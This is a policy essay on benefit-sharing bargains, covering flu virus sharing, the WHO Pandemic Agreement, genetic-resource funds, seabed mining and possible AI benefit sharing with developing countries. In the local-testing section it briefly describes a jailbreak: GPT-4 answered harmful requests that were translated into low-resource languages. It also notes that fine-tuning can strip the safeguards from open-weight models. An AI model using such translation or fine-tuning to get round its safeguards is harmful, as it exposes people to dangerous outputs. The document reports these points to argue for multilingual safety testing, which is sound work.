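In the nuclear bargain, a few exporters held the technology and most developing countries could only ask for it. Developing countries bargain from a stronger position when they have something that rich countries need. A vaccine company in Europe, for example, may depend on a virus sample from a patient in Jakarta. Developing countries have sought similar bargains over plants and other genetic resources, and over minerals on the ocean floor, with much less success.

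### Indonesia's refusal to share bird flu viruses

For decades, countries sent influenza viruses free to a network of laboratories run by the World Health Organization (WHO). The network tracked new strains and passed useful ones to vaccine makers. In late 2006 Indonesia, which had been hit hard by H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending samples. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, traces the decision to an Australian company that had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. WHO also acknowledged that some users had sought patents on modified viruses without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia complained that poor countries gave their viruses away and then could not afford the vaccines.

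No treaty clearly obliged Indonesia to share virus samples. Indonesia relied on the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives countries control over the genetic resources in their territory. Fidler thought the convention was a poor fit because it rewards countries for resources they have looked after, whereas bird flu had spread to Indonesia and everyone wanted to get rid of it. The United States argued that new international health regulations, due to take effect in June 2007, required countries to share samples without preconditions. But the regulations mention only "public health information", and it was unclear whether that included samples.

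In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered $18 million to six developing countries, including Indonesia, for vaccine factories and a stockpile. The dispute continued, and in May WHO's member states asked the agency to work out new terms for sharing both viruses and benefits. Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, but governments did not settle the terms until May 2011.

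The refusal worked because WHO had no other source for the strains circulating in Indonesia. It also risked lives in Indonesia and abroad. If H5N1 had begun to spread easily between people in 2007, scientists would have been slower to notice and to start on a vaccine.

### The 2011 influenza framework

The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework covers flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. It uses two standard contracts. Laboratories in WHO's network accept the first when they join. Outsiders, such as vaccine companies and universities, sign the second to receive samples. They may normally pass the samples on only to others who have signed a contract with WHO.

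The text published by WHO gives makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs six options, and each company must choose at least two. It can donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, or reserve at least 10 per cent for WHO at affordable prices. WHO can negotiate either figure within a range of 5 to 20 per cent. There are two similar options for antivirals. The last two options are to license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries, either for a reasonable royalty or for none. A company could therefore donate nothing and instead reserve some vaccine at an affordable price and offer licences.

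Companies that use the network must also pay half of its running costs every year. Those costs were about $56.5 million in 2010, so the companies' share would be about $28 million. The companies have paid $350 million so far, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, or roughly $25 million a year since payments began in 2012. The money has supported laboratories, disease surveillance and drug regulators in 86 countries. Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat*, acknowledges that the funds are limited and only supplement other sources. But the payments are regular, and no donor government has to approve them each year.

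WHO has signed more than 100 contracts with outside recipients and secured about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production. AMSA International's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 WHO had 19 contracts with manufacturers of pandemic products, eight of them signed that year, covering more than 900 million vaccine doses. At two doses per person, that would be enough for about 450 million people, while more than six billion people live in low- and middle-income countries.

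Hampton (2023), in *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole*, criticises WHO for consistently getting too little from manufacturers and doubts that the framework will work as intended. Contracts signed since then weaken the criticism, but the doubt remains because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011 to test the framework. The contracts also bind only companies, so a government could still block vaccine exports, as India did in 2021 when its own COVID-19 cases surged.

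### The Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex

The influenza framework did not cover COVID-19, which is caused by a different virus. Rich countries bought most of the early vaccines, and the WTO's patent decision came too late to help much. Developing countries therefore wanted terms that would cover any pathogen with pandemic potential. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of talks.

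Manufacturers that take part will have to make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, as they produce them. They must donate at least half of that, or 10 per cent of production, and reserve the rest at affordable prices, according to The Peninsula. These terms are firmer than the influenza framework's list of options, which lets a company offer a licence instead of a donation. But governments have not agreed on what "affordable" means. Indonesia proposed defining it as the verified cost of production plus a capped margin, with the percentage left blank, according to a table from the South Centre (2025).

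Technology transfer was the last dispute before the deal. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) describes final talks that ran for more than 24 hours without a break, in which some countries insisted that all transfers be voluntary and others wanted stronger obligations. The final text left transfers to mutual agreement.

Governments left the details of pathogen access and benefit sharing to an annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement, and they cannot ratify the agreement until they adopt the annex. They missed their first deadline in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder 2026) compares the two main proposals. The African countries would keep samples and raw data in national and regional institutions, and users would accept binding terms early. The European Union would link existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several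 kinds of access.

Much of the argument is about contracts. In December 2025 more than 80 countries submitted draft standard contracts that would link access to viruses with benefit-sharing from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that imposing the full terms on every user from the earliest stage would slow research and might drive scientists to find viruses elsewhere. The EU's negotiator dismissed the "transactional approach". Indonesia answered, on behalf of a group of developing countries, that there is "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to" (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

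The two sides may be closer than this suggests, because Buder finds legally binding contracts in both proposals. The proposals differ mainly over who must sign and when. Shao (2026), in *Beyond frictionless access*, suggests a compromise in which public health laboratories and non-commercial scientists get quick access, and obligations begin when someone uses the material to develop a product. This would protect early research, but someone would have to trace each sample or sequence through several laboratories to the company that eventually profits.

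In September, negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After another round in November, they repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The United States left WHO in January 2026, so American companies would owe a share of their vaccines only if they signed a contract to get access.

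### Genetic resources and the digital loophole

The Nagoya Protocol, in force since October 2014, is a more general bargain of the same kind. It builds on the Convention on Biological Diversity and covers plants, animals and microbes. A company or scientist who wants to use a country's genetic resources must first get the government's consent and agree on terms, including how to share any benefits. Each provider negotiates with each user, whereas under the influenza framework WHO arranges terms once for everyone.

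The protocol has produced many national laws but little money. In one of the better-known cases, South Africa's rooibos tea industry agreed in 2019 to pay Khoi and San communities 1.5 per cent of the price farmers receive. The first payment, in 2022, was about 12 million rand (roughly $700,000). It came from a domestic industry that the government could regulate directly. *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* finds that laws alone do not secure a fair share, even for strong advocates such as Brazil and Namibia. Brazil is in a stronger negotiating position than Namibia because it has its own research and drug industry.

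One-to-one negotiation works badly for viruses because they can spread before a deal is reached. In 2009 laboratories had the new pandemic flu virus within days, and *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines* reports concern that the Nagoya Protocol could now delay such sharing. In 2016 Brazilian law held up access to samples of the Zika virus. Brazil lost its bargaining power when Zika reached Puerto Rico, where American government scientists could collect samples (*Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*).

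Digital sequence data creates an even larger problem, because companies can use it to design tests and vaccines without receiving a sample. Once a laboratory has read a virus's genetic code, it can post the code in a public database, and companies worked from such data at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The Nagoya Protocol refers to genetic "material", so most lawyers think it does not cover the data. The influenza framework's contracts apply only to physical samples, and in 2011 governments left the question of data for later.

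The loophole matters less than it could for influenza. Hampton notes that all the major flu vaccine makers have signed contracts, which still bind them if they later work only from data. A new company that never needed a sample could still avoid signing.

Governments tried to close the wider loophole in 2024 with the Cali Fund. The suggested contribution for companies that use sequence data is 1 per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of turnover. Payment is voluntary, and a company that pays nothing can still use the databases. By October 2026 the fund had collected $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). At the suggested turnover rate, one company with a turnover of $7.1 million would contribute about that much in a year. At the October summit in Armenia, the president's draft decision kept the rates and proposed a working group (Convention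 on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*).

The influenza framework has raised about 49,000 times as much money as the Cali Fund. It has had longer, but the larger difference is that flu companies need new samples whenever the virus changes, and they get them through a network that requires them to pay.

### The seabed: a demand that went too far

Lumps of rock containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese cover parts of the deep ocean floor. In the 1970s, developing countries hoped mining them would pay for development. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals beyond national limits "the common heritage of mankind" and created an International Seabed Authority to license mining. The authority would also have its own mining company, called the Enterprise.

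A company that applied for a licence had to propose two sites of similar value, and the authority would reserve one for the Enterprise or a developing country. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable equipment on the open market, the company had to supply its own technology on fair commercial terms. It had the same duty to a developing country that worked a reserved site. The duty would last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

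The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign, and most other industrial countries signed but did not ratify. They objected to having to transfer technology to a competitor, even for payment. They also disliked the limits on production, the cost of financing the Enterprise and the voting rules. Some passed their own seabed mining laws and agreed not to license overlapping sites.

By 1993, enough countries had ratified the convention for it to take effect, but nearly all of them were developing countries. Metal prices had fallen and nobody was mining. A new agreement in 1994 cancelled the compulsory transfer of technology and the production limits. The Enterprise would now have to look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures, and the authority could only ask companies and their governments to help. Germany joined that year, and Japan, France and Britain followed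 by 1997. The US Senate has never approved the convention.

Developing countries had the votes to write the 1982 seabed rules but did not control the minerals. The companies with ships and equipment could wait and lose little while mineral prices were low. Even the 1994 compromise has produced no mining revenue to share, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law rather than the international rules. Indonesia, by contrast, had asked for less and held virus samples that nobody else could supply.

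The high seas biodiversity treaty, which took effect in January 2026, deals with a similar problem more modestly. It covers genetic resources from waters beyond national limits, such as a deep-sea microbe that yields a useful enzyme, and digital sequence data on those resources. Users must report what they collect and how they use it, and must deposit samples and data where other scientists can access them. Technology is transferred on agreed terms, with preferential terms for developing countries.

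Developed members start paying before anyone sells a product. Until members agree on a permanent way to share profits, each developed member pays a special fund an extra sum equal to half of its contribution to the treaty's budget. A country that needs time to apply the permanent method can delay it for up to four years. The early payments will probably be small, because they depend on the cost of running the treaty. France and Spain were among the first 60 members, whereas hardly any industrial country was among the first 60 to ratify the Law of the Sea. This treaty's milder terms probably helped, since industrial countries had less to object to, but the terms are milder because they promise developing countries less.

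### What developing countries could supply or withhold in AI

Some governments already mention their minerals and data when they talk about AI. How much they could get in return depends on how quickly a frontier AI state could find another source, and on whether its companies need these supplies once or repeatedly.

| Supply | Examples of holders | Alternatives for frontier AI states |
|---|---|---|
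| Minerals | Democratic Republic of Congo, Indonesia, Chile | Other mines, stockpiles, substitutes |
| Power and data centre sites | Gulf monarchies, India, Malaysia, Brazil | Many competing hosts, including at home |
| Published text | Every country | Copies that developers already have |
| New local data | Hospitals, broadcasters, universities | Slow and costly collection |
| Incident reports and local tests | Every country that uses AI | Company records, for some systems only |

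**Minerals.** The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about 70 per cent of the world's cobalt. It suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, and the price more than doubled within the year. The country can clearly move the cobalt price, but this would hardly affect AI companies. Data centres need cobalt mainly for backup batteries, and cobalt-free batteries are already common. Chips contain only small amounts of most scarce metals, so manufacturers can stockpile these metals or outbid other buyers. China, itself a frontier AI state, has the strongest position in minerals because it refines most of the world's rare earths and nearly all of its gallium.

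The best counterexample is Indonesia, which mines more than half of the world's nickel and banned exports of raw ore in 2020. Chinese companies then built smelters there, though a WTO panel later ruled against the ban. So a dominant supplier can attract factories to process its ore. Using nickel to gain access to AI models would be much harder, because the companies that buy nickel do not make models.

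AI developers in the United States and Europe can wait years for a large electricity connection, so a country that can quickly supply a gigawatt has something valuable to offer. But it competes with many other countries, and a developer who dislikes its terms can build elsewhere. The host gains leverage after construction because the buildings and power lines cannot be moved. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain, because the terms that attracted an investor look less binding once the money is spent. The effect is limited in AI because chips go out of date within a few years and the United States can refuse export licenses for replacements. Threatening to cut the power would also deter future investors.

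The Gulf monarchies, India, Malaysia and perhaps Brazil could therefore offer sites in return for chips or training places, especially before they sign the first contracts. Most of the least developed countries lack the electricity to do this.

**Data and languages.** Published text, like a published gene sequence, gives a government little to bargain with. Developers have already copied most of what is online, and no government can withdraw it. Unreleased data, such as hospital records or recordings of rarely written languages, is worth more. Researchers at the University of Pretoria have drafted a licence that lets users in developing countries work freely with African language data but expects others to share benefits. The licence resembles the Nagoya Protocol and faces the same difficulty of tracing how the data is later used. It is very hard to prove that one set of recordings contributed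 to a model trained on trillions of words.

Developers also need most data only once, and data in a language with few paying customers may not be worth buying. India's market of several hundred million internet users is an advantage that companies cannot copy. India could make access to that market depend on the terms a developer offers for data.

**Incident reports and testing.** These resemble virus samples most closely, because they come from particular places and lose value unless new ones keep arriving. If criminals in Lagos use an open-weight model to attack a bank, the bank and the Nigerian police hold the evidence. The developer has no record, because the model ran on someone else's computer. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer may know more about the incident than the government does, so the government's reports are easier to replace.

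Local testing has a similar value. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to answer harmful requests by translating them into languages such as Zulu and Guarani, because its safeguards were much weaker outside English. Developers may have fixed that weakness in newer models, but each new model needs testing again by people who know the language and can judge whether an answer is dangerous. Developers can hire some of these people directly, so a government only partly controls the supply. It has much more control over site inspections and police help.

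No single country has much power here. If Kenya withheld its reports, developers would probably see a similar failure in Nigeria or India soon afterwards, just as American scientists found Zika in Puerto Rico. A large group acting together would be much harder to replace. But its members would also suffer if a warning came late, and other governments would have good reason to call them reckless.

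The influenza framework suggests a better method than withholding reports. Governments could send every serious incident report to a shared centre immediately, and developers would have to sign a standard contract before using the full collection or the network of local testers. The contract could require an annual payment towards the centre's costs. Urgent warnings would go to everyone, whether or not they had signed. Companies might decide that their own records were good enough and refuse to sign, just as most users of gene sequences have ignored the Cali Fund. Governments with large markets would then have to make the contract a condition of selling AI services there. The condition should specify payments and services rather than access to model weights, because demanding weights would probably keep companies away, as compulsory technology transfer did in seabed mining.

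## What an AI agreement could offer: compute, model access, money and skills

Frontier AI states and their companies could offer far more than a fee for incident reports. Benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social gains. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three categories: sharing the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns.

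People who support benefit sharing differ on who should receive the benefits. A development agency wants them to reach everyone, but a negotiator who wants countries to sign must be able to withhold them from those that don't.

Dennis and colleagues also describe five challenges for benefit sharing. Markets may spread AI without help, which would make it redundant. Governments and companies may be unwilling to pay for it. Wider access may put dangerous capabilities in more hands or add competitors to a race. Rivalry between leading states may rule out sharing anything valuable. Powerful states may use the benefits to coerce countries that come to rely on them.

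*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford, includes safety in its definition of benefit-sharing. The framework has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The third pillar brings it close to a bargain, since the countries that gain technology would also help to keep its most dangerous forms from spreading.

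### Chips and data centre time

Compute is scarce, and a country can use it to train a new model, adapt an existing one or run an application. Dennis and colleagues expect frontier AI states to be reluctant to give chips away, and think two other methods are more feasible. Governments could pool computing power and let researchers apply for time on it, much as European states share the physics laboratory CERN. Or they could subsidise cloud computing for chosen developers.

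India already does something similar at home. It plans to make more than 38,000 AI processors available as public infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), and approved users pay about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. India has also proposed a platform called Maitri through which countries would share compute, data and models. Another possible venue is the G20, discussed in *Equitable Compute Cooperation and the Role of the G20*, an Oxford paper from September 2026. In the G20, the poorest countries would depend on the African Union to speak for them.

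Whether a country should buy or rent depends on how much it would use the chips. Renting 16 H100s around the clock at an assumed $2 per chip per hour would cost $280,000 a year, so buying them for about $500,000 would pay off in under two years, not counting electricity and staff. If researchers needed the chips only a quarter of the time, renting would cost $70,000 a year and buying would take about seven years to pay off, by which time the chips would be out of date. A country with few AI developers should usually rent.

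Renting is also easier for the country, which needs a good internet connection but not the steady power, cooling and engineers that a data centre requires. But it leaves users dependent on the provider. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends software that users can move to another provider and contracts that protect their data.

Chips that a country owns pose a greater security risk than cloud access, because someone could resell them or use them to train a dangerous model in secret. A cloud provider can monitor its customers and cut off the service, so recipients could lose access. In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) call on the G7, a group of rich democracies, to give enforceable guarantees of lasting access. Sharing compute on a large scale also risks bringing a country close enough to the AI frontier to join the race.

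Chips are easy to withhold from non-members, since the United States already decides who may buy the best ones. Dennis and colleagues warn that a frontier AI state could abuse this power by restricting trade that would otherwise have happened, then offering to lift the restriction if a country signs the agreement. In the earlier worked example, that would count as a penalty for staying out, not a side payment. To offer a real benefit, an agreement would have to give members more compute than they could have bought before the restrictions began.

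### Paid-for access to models

Customers use a company's proprietary models through an app or an application programming interface (API), which connects the models to other software. An agreement could pay for vouchers for this access, or require companies to charge less in poorer countries. Alternatively, Belfield describes the developer transferring the model to a licensed and monitored organisation. A regional data centre in Nairobi could then serve East Africa even if an American company changed its terms, but thieves would have one more place to steal the model from.

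In early 2025, a month of moderate use of a leading model through an API cost about $18, according to Dennis and colleagues. This was 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. At that price, access for 100,000 teachers would cost $21.6 million a year. The price of a given level of capability has kept falling, though newer models often use far more computation on each task. The teachers would also need devices, connections and a model that works well in their language.

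This form of access is safer than handing over the model, because the developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests and suspend accounts. The developer can also easily withhold it. In January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in seven UN member states, including China, Iran and Russia. But nearly every other country could already buy access, so an agreement would have to offer more, such as a discount, guaranteed capacity when demand is high or early use of unreleased systems.

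Tools for defending computer networks would be a good thing to offer. Dennis and colleagues point out that sharing them could prevent attacks from spreading across borders, so the giver would benefit too. Frontier AI states would be unwise to withhold these tools from non-members, because malware that takes hold in an unprotected hospital network can easily spread to a member country.

### Open-weight models

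An open-weight model is free to download but can be expensive to run. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so a hospital would need two servers, costing about $500,000 in total, unless it used a compressed version. Smaller models can run on a single chip or even a laptop.

Narrow models can bring large benefits without much computing power. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (2026) notes that running a weather model takes far less computation than training one. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, made partly with a model Google had published. The forecasts went out by text message, so farmers needed only a phone to receive them.

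The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), which reports on a workshop that fed into the Oxford framework, proposes building public infrastructure around such models. Countries would commit to open-weight models, more representative data and responsible licences. An Indian supercomputing centre could become the first hub, hosting multilingual models, giving out computing credits and training officials from partner countries. The hub might support models such as Nigeria's multilingual N-ATLAS.

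The workshop also suggested pooling patents on important AI techniques, as the Medicines Patent Pool does for drugs. This would probably achieve less than patent pooling did for HIV treatment, because an AI developer with a patent licence would still need chips, data and methods that rivals keep secret.

Open-weight models are the hardest benefit to make safe, since users can remove the safeguards with further training. Member countries also cannot keep the models to themselves, because a single person who downloads a copy can share it worldwide.

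Countries can download open-weight models whether or not they join an agreement, so these models give them no reason to join. They also make staying out more attractive, which means the agreement must offer more to persuade countries to sign. If an agreement restricted new releases, it could limit the loss to developing countries by guaranteeing that developers may always publish models below a stated risk level. It could then offer only to members what a download does not include, such as servers, technical support and money to adapt a model to local languages.

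### Money from profits and taxes

Cash is the most flexible benefit. A country without reliable electricity can spend it on power lines, and does not need AI specialists to receive it. Cash also adds little security risk and is easy to withhold from non-members, but it is difficult to find someone to provide it.

Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to donate part of any very large profits. For example, a hypothetical company that promised 1 per cent of its annual profit above $100 billion would donate $1 billion if it made $200 billion, and nothing if it made $90 billion. The promise costs little when the company makes it, but shareholders have good reason to resist once the donation becomes large. OpenAI capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to its non-profit parent, then removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

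Frontier AI states could instead tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid. Their aid record is discouraging, since only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023. Dennis and colleagues also discuss an international fund that would own shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. The fund would act as a kind of insurance, because its income would tend to rise as AI disrupted more jobs.

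*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use by the token, the small unit of text that models read and write. It argues that the countries that host chips and AI companies can now decide how to tax them, while everyone else loses out. If governments collected the tax where users live, Kenya would earn revenue from AI use there without asking for aid, but the tax could also make AI more expensive for Kenyans. T20 South Africa, part of a network of think tanks that advises the G20, also sees taxation as a way to spread AI's value between countries.

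The main political obstacle is American opposition to taxes on digital services. In 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries that imposed such taxes. Canada dropped its tax that June, and India had already abolished its levy on online advertising during trade talks with Washington. An American promise not to retaliate against a modest AI tax would therefore be a benefit in itself. The United States could limit the promise to members of the agreement, and would not need Congress to approve an aid budget for it.

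### The proposed Global Fund for AI

The most detailed plan for raising and spending money is in UN Secretary-General António Guterres's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity.

| Tier | Typical situation | Most suitable finance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Unreliable power and internet, few experts, usually no AI strategy | Grants, aid and domestic revenue |
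| 1: AI experimenters | Basic computing in universities or ministries, pilot projects | Mostly the same |
| 2: AI ready | National data centres or computing clusters, some start-ups | Development banks combined with private investors |
| 3: AI-enabled | Wide use of AI, stable power, skilled workforce | The same, with more private money |
| 4: AI developers | Ability to train large general-purpose models | Mainly private investment |

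The fund would help tier 0 countries reach tier 1 by giving them a minimum of skills, compute, data and reusable models, along with a national strategy. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. The Secretary-General estimated that $1 billion to $3 billion could bring a group of countries to tier 1 in two to four years. Independent experts would assess proposals, and the fund could release money as countries reached agreed milestones. A safety agreement could make a working office for incident reports one of those milestones.

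The General Assembly had asked only for voluntary ways to raise the money. One suggestion is that large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions. Even at the top rate, raising $1 billion would take donations on $2 trillion of transactions. The United Nations report cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. That is only about $130 million a year, and the charge is compulsory in France, its main contributor. A closer precedent for voluntary company donations is the Cali Fund for genetic data, which has raised $7,085.

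Another suggestion is to copy the vaccine bonds of Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. Donors sign binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against them so that Gavi can spend the money early. This suits vaccines, which protect people for years, better than data centres, whose chips would be obsolete long before donors finished paying for them. Creditors could also cancel part of a country's debt if it spent the same amount on AI capacity. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh would instead work through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, and cite the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects, as a model.

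At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a global AI fund, which he said was under 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). By mid-2026 the fund was still a proposal. Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that he would soon present recommendations for it. The clearest offers by then were in kind. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported training network.

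Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together made roughly $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, much of it in data centres. At that rate, the $3 billion target equals less than three days of their spending. The estimate below shows how much compute the target might buy for the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. It divides the money equally because the UN's report expects the minimum capacity to be of similar size everywhere.

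| Worked estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
| Global Fund target | $3 billion |
| Share for each of 92 countries | $32.6 million |
| Half of that share, for hardware | $16.3 million |
| H100s at the 2025 price of $31,250 | About 520 |
| Power for the chips, before cooling | About 0.36 megawatts |

All 92 countries together would have about 48,000 chips, not many more than India plans for its own researchers. Five hundred chips would still greatly expand what a university in Malawi could do. But under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the site would need inspectors, and its chips could reach the training ceiling in about 23 days. Governments that wrote both texts would be paying for equipment they then had to restrict.

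The sum is much larger relative to the cost of administering safety rules. If that cost were $125 million a year for 100 countries, the invented figure used earlier, $3 billion would cover it for 24 years.

### Skills and safety testing

Training is cheap compared with chips, but the people trained often leave. In 2022, only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there, and the largest AI companies pay top researchers more than $1 million a year. An agreement should therefore fund jobs as well as courses. The evidence that short courses work is weak. According to the UN's financing report, more than 87 per cent of graduates of a German course for policymakers "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". But the figure has no comparison group, and governments that send officials on such a course are probably already planning a strategy.

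Kenya already belongs to the international network of government AI safety institutes, which in 2025 tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. A small team with paid access to models can do this work without a data centre. The Oxford workshop also proposed that developing countries lead a review of how AI has helped and harmed their people after its release. This would give developers evidence that they cannot produce in their own laboratories.

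Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities carries some security risk, because testers need to know which answers would help someone build a weapon and may need models with weaker safeguards. An agreement could open general testing to all members and restrict tests involving biology or hacking to vetted staff.

Members could keep the salaries, model access and shared results for themselves, but they would gain little, because they also want dangerous failures in non-member countries to be found. Offering skills and testing is therefore a weak incentive to join, but it helps members comply. A country that agrees to report incidents gets the staff to do it, as with the national ozone units.

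### What limits adoption in poorer countries

The most basic limit is connectivity. Only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, compared with around 90 per cent in Europe and the Americas. One study that Dennis and colleagues cite found that 47 per cent of city dwellers in sub-Saharan Africa had internet access, against 12 per cent of people in the countryside. More phone masts would solve only part of this. According to GSMA, the mobile industry association, about 4 per cent of the world's people live outside the range of mobile broadband, while 38 per cent live within range but do not use mobile internet. Many of them cannot afford a suitable phone or do not know how to use one.

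A panel of specialists from the World Bank, the Gates Foundation and universities named other obstacles at the New Delhi summit. Digital Watch's *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure* (2026) lists five: energy, computing power, data, talent and frameworks for responsible AI. The panel said that less than 2 per cent of the world's datasets represent sub-Saharan Africa.

Field experiments suggest that people also need help to use AI well. In Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group of the 640 small-business owners in their study access to a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on business performance. Owners who had been doing well did about 15 per cent better with it, while those who had been struggling did about 8 per cent worse, possibly because they asked for help with harder problems. Free access to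 a model could therefore widen the gap between people in the same town.

Results were better where an organisation built AI into its work. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested a tool that checked clinicians' decisions across nearly 40,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, though patients did not report clearly better recoveries. Penda had redesigned the tool to fit the clinicians' routine and coached them to use it. OpenAI, which supplied the model, also helped run the study.

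In Nigeria, World Bank researchers studied a six-week after-school programme in which pupils used a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. The pupils' test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large gain for such a short course. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from the chatbot and how much from the additional teaching.

Both successful projects relied on working computers, connections and trained local staff. A voucher for model access would have paid for none of these.

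### Would markets spread AI anyway?

Markets have already spread basic access widely. By 2024, users in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 and related models hundreds of millions of times. Companies have also begun to lower prices in poorer countries. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues observed that no leading developer adjusted its subscription price for local incomes. That August, OpenAI launched a cheaper subscription in India at 399 rupees (about $4.50) a month, and soon offered a year for free. An agreement that paid for basic chatbot access in India would therefore fund something companies already offered for free.

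Malawi's market, unlike India's, is too small to attract such offers. Microsoft estimated that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the global North used AI tools in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 per cent in the South, and that the gap had grown since the first half of the year. The estimate relies partly on data from Microsoft's own products, but such a gap would be expected if, as the UN's financing report says, returns in tiers 0 and 1 are usually too low to attract enough private investment.

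Companies can't earn much from useful work that has few paying customers, such as testing a model in a language with 200,000 speakers or running a power line to a rural clinic. Markets also don't protect buyers from sudden price rises or new export bans. Benefit sharing therefore adds little for an office worker in Delhi who wants a chatbot, but it can help a ministry in Malawi that needs engineers or an Indian laboratory that needs a dependable supply of advanced chips.

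The laboratory's request is the hardest to meet. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread, and Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when the capabilities matter most strategically. Large quantities of chips and early access to unreleased models would be the strongest inducements to join, because countries cannot easily get them elsewhere, but frontier AI states are least willing to give them. Electricity, salaries and local testing raise far fewer objections, so negotiators could offer the poorest countries a worthwhile package well before settling what to offer India or the Gulf monarchies.

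## What developing-country governments want, and the competing offers from China and the United States

Governments of developing countries set out their demands on AI at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July, and in speeches at the UN in September. Most want to help write the rules, to get help with computing power and money, and to be free to build their own systems. They disagree about whether anyone should slow down frontier AI. China and the United States are offering these countries AI with almost no safety obligations.

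Speeches are only a rough guide to what a government would accept in negotiations, because a government gives up nothing by making them and often intends them for a domestic audience.

### A say in the rules

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the General Assembly that AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said Africa must have a stake in writing them. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) includes both speeches. At the Security Council, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, refused to let developing countries become "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026). She also objected to these countries receiving standards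 they had played too little part in writing.

The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asks for developing countries to have a substantive role in setting technical standards, safety approaches and evaluation methods, and for help building institutions that can test AI systems. A safety agreement that gave these countries real work in testing would therefore meet one of their demands.

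Attendance alone will not satisfy developing-country governments. Delegations from 163 countries came to the UN Dialogue in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, but the Dialogue cannot bind anyone. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye wants a UN convention on AI and called a common legal framework "long overdue". But a month earlier, Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, observed that nobody at the UN was discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

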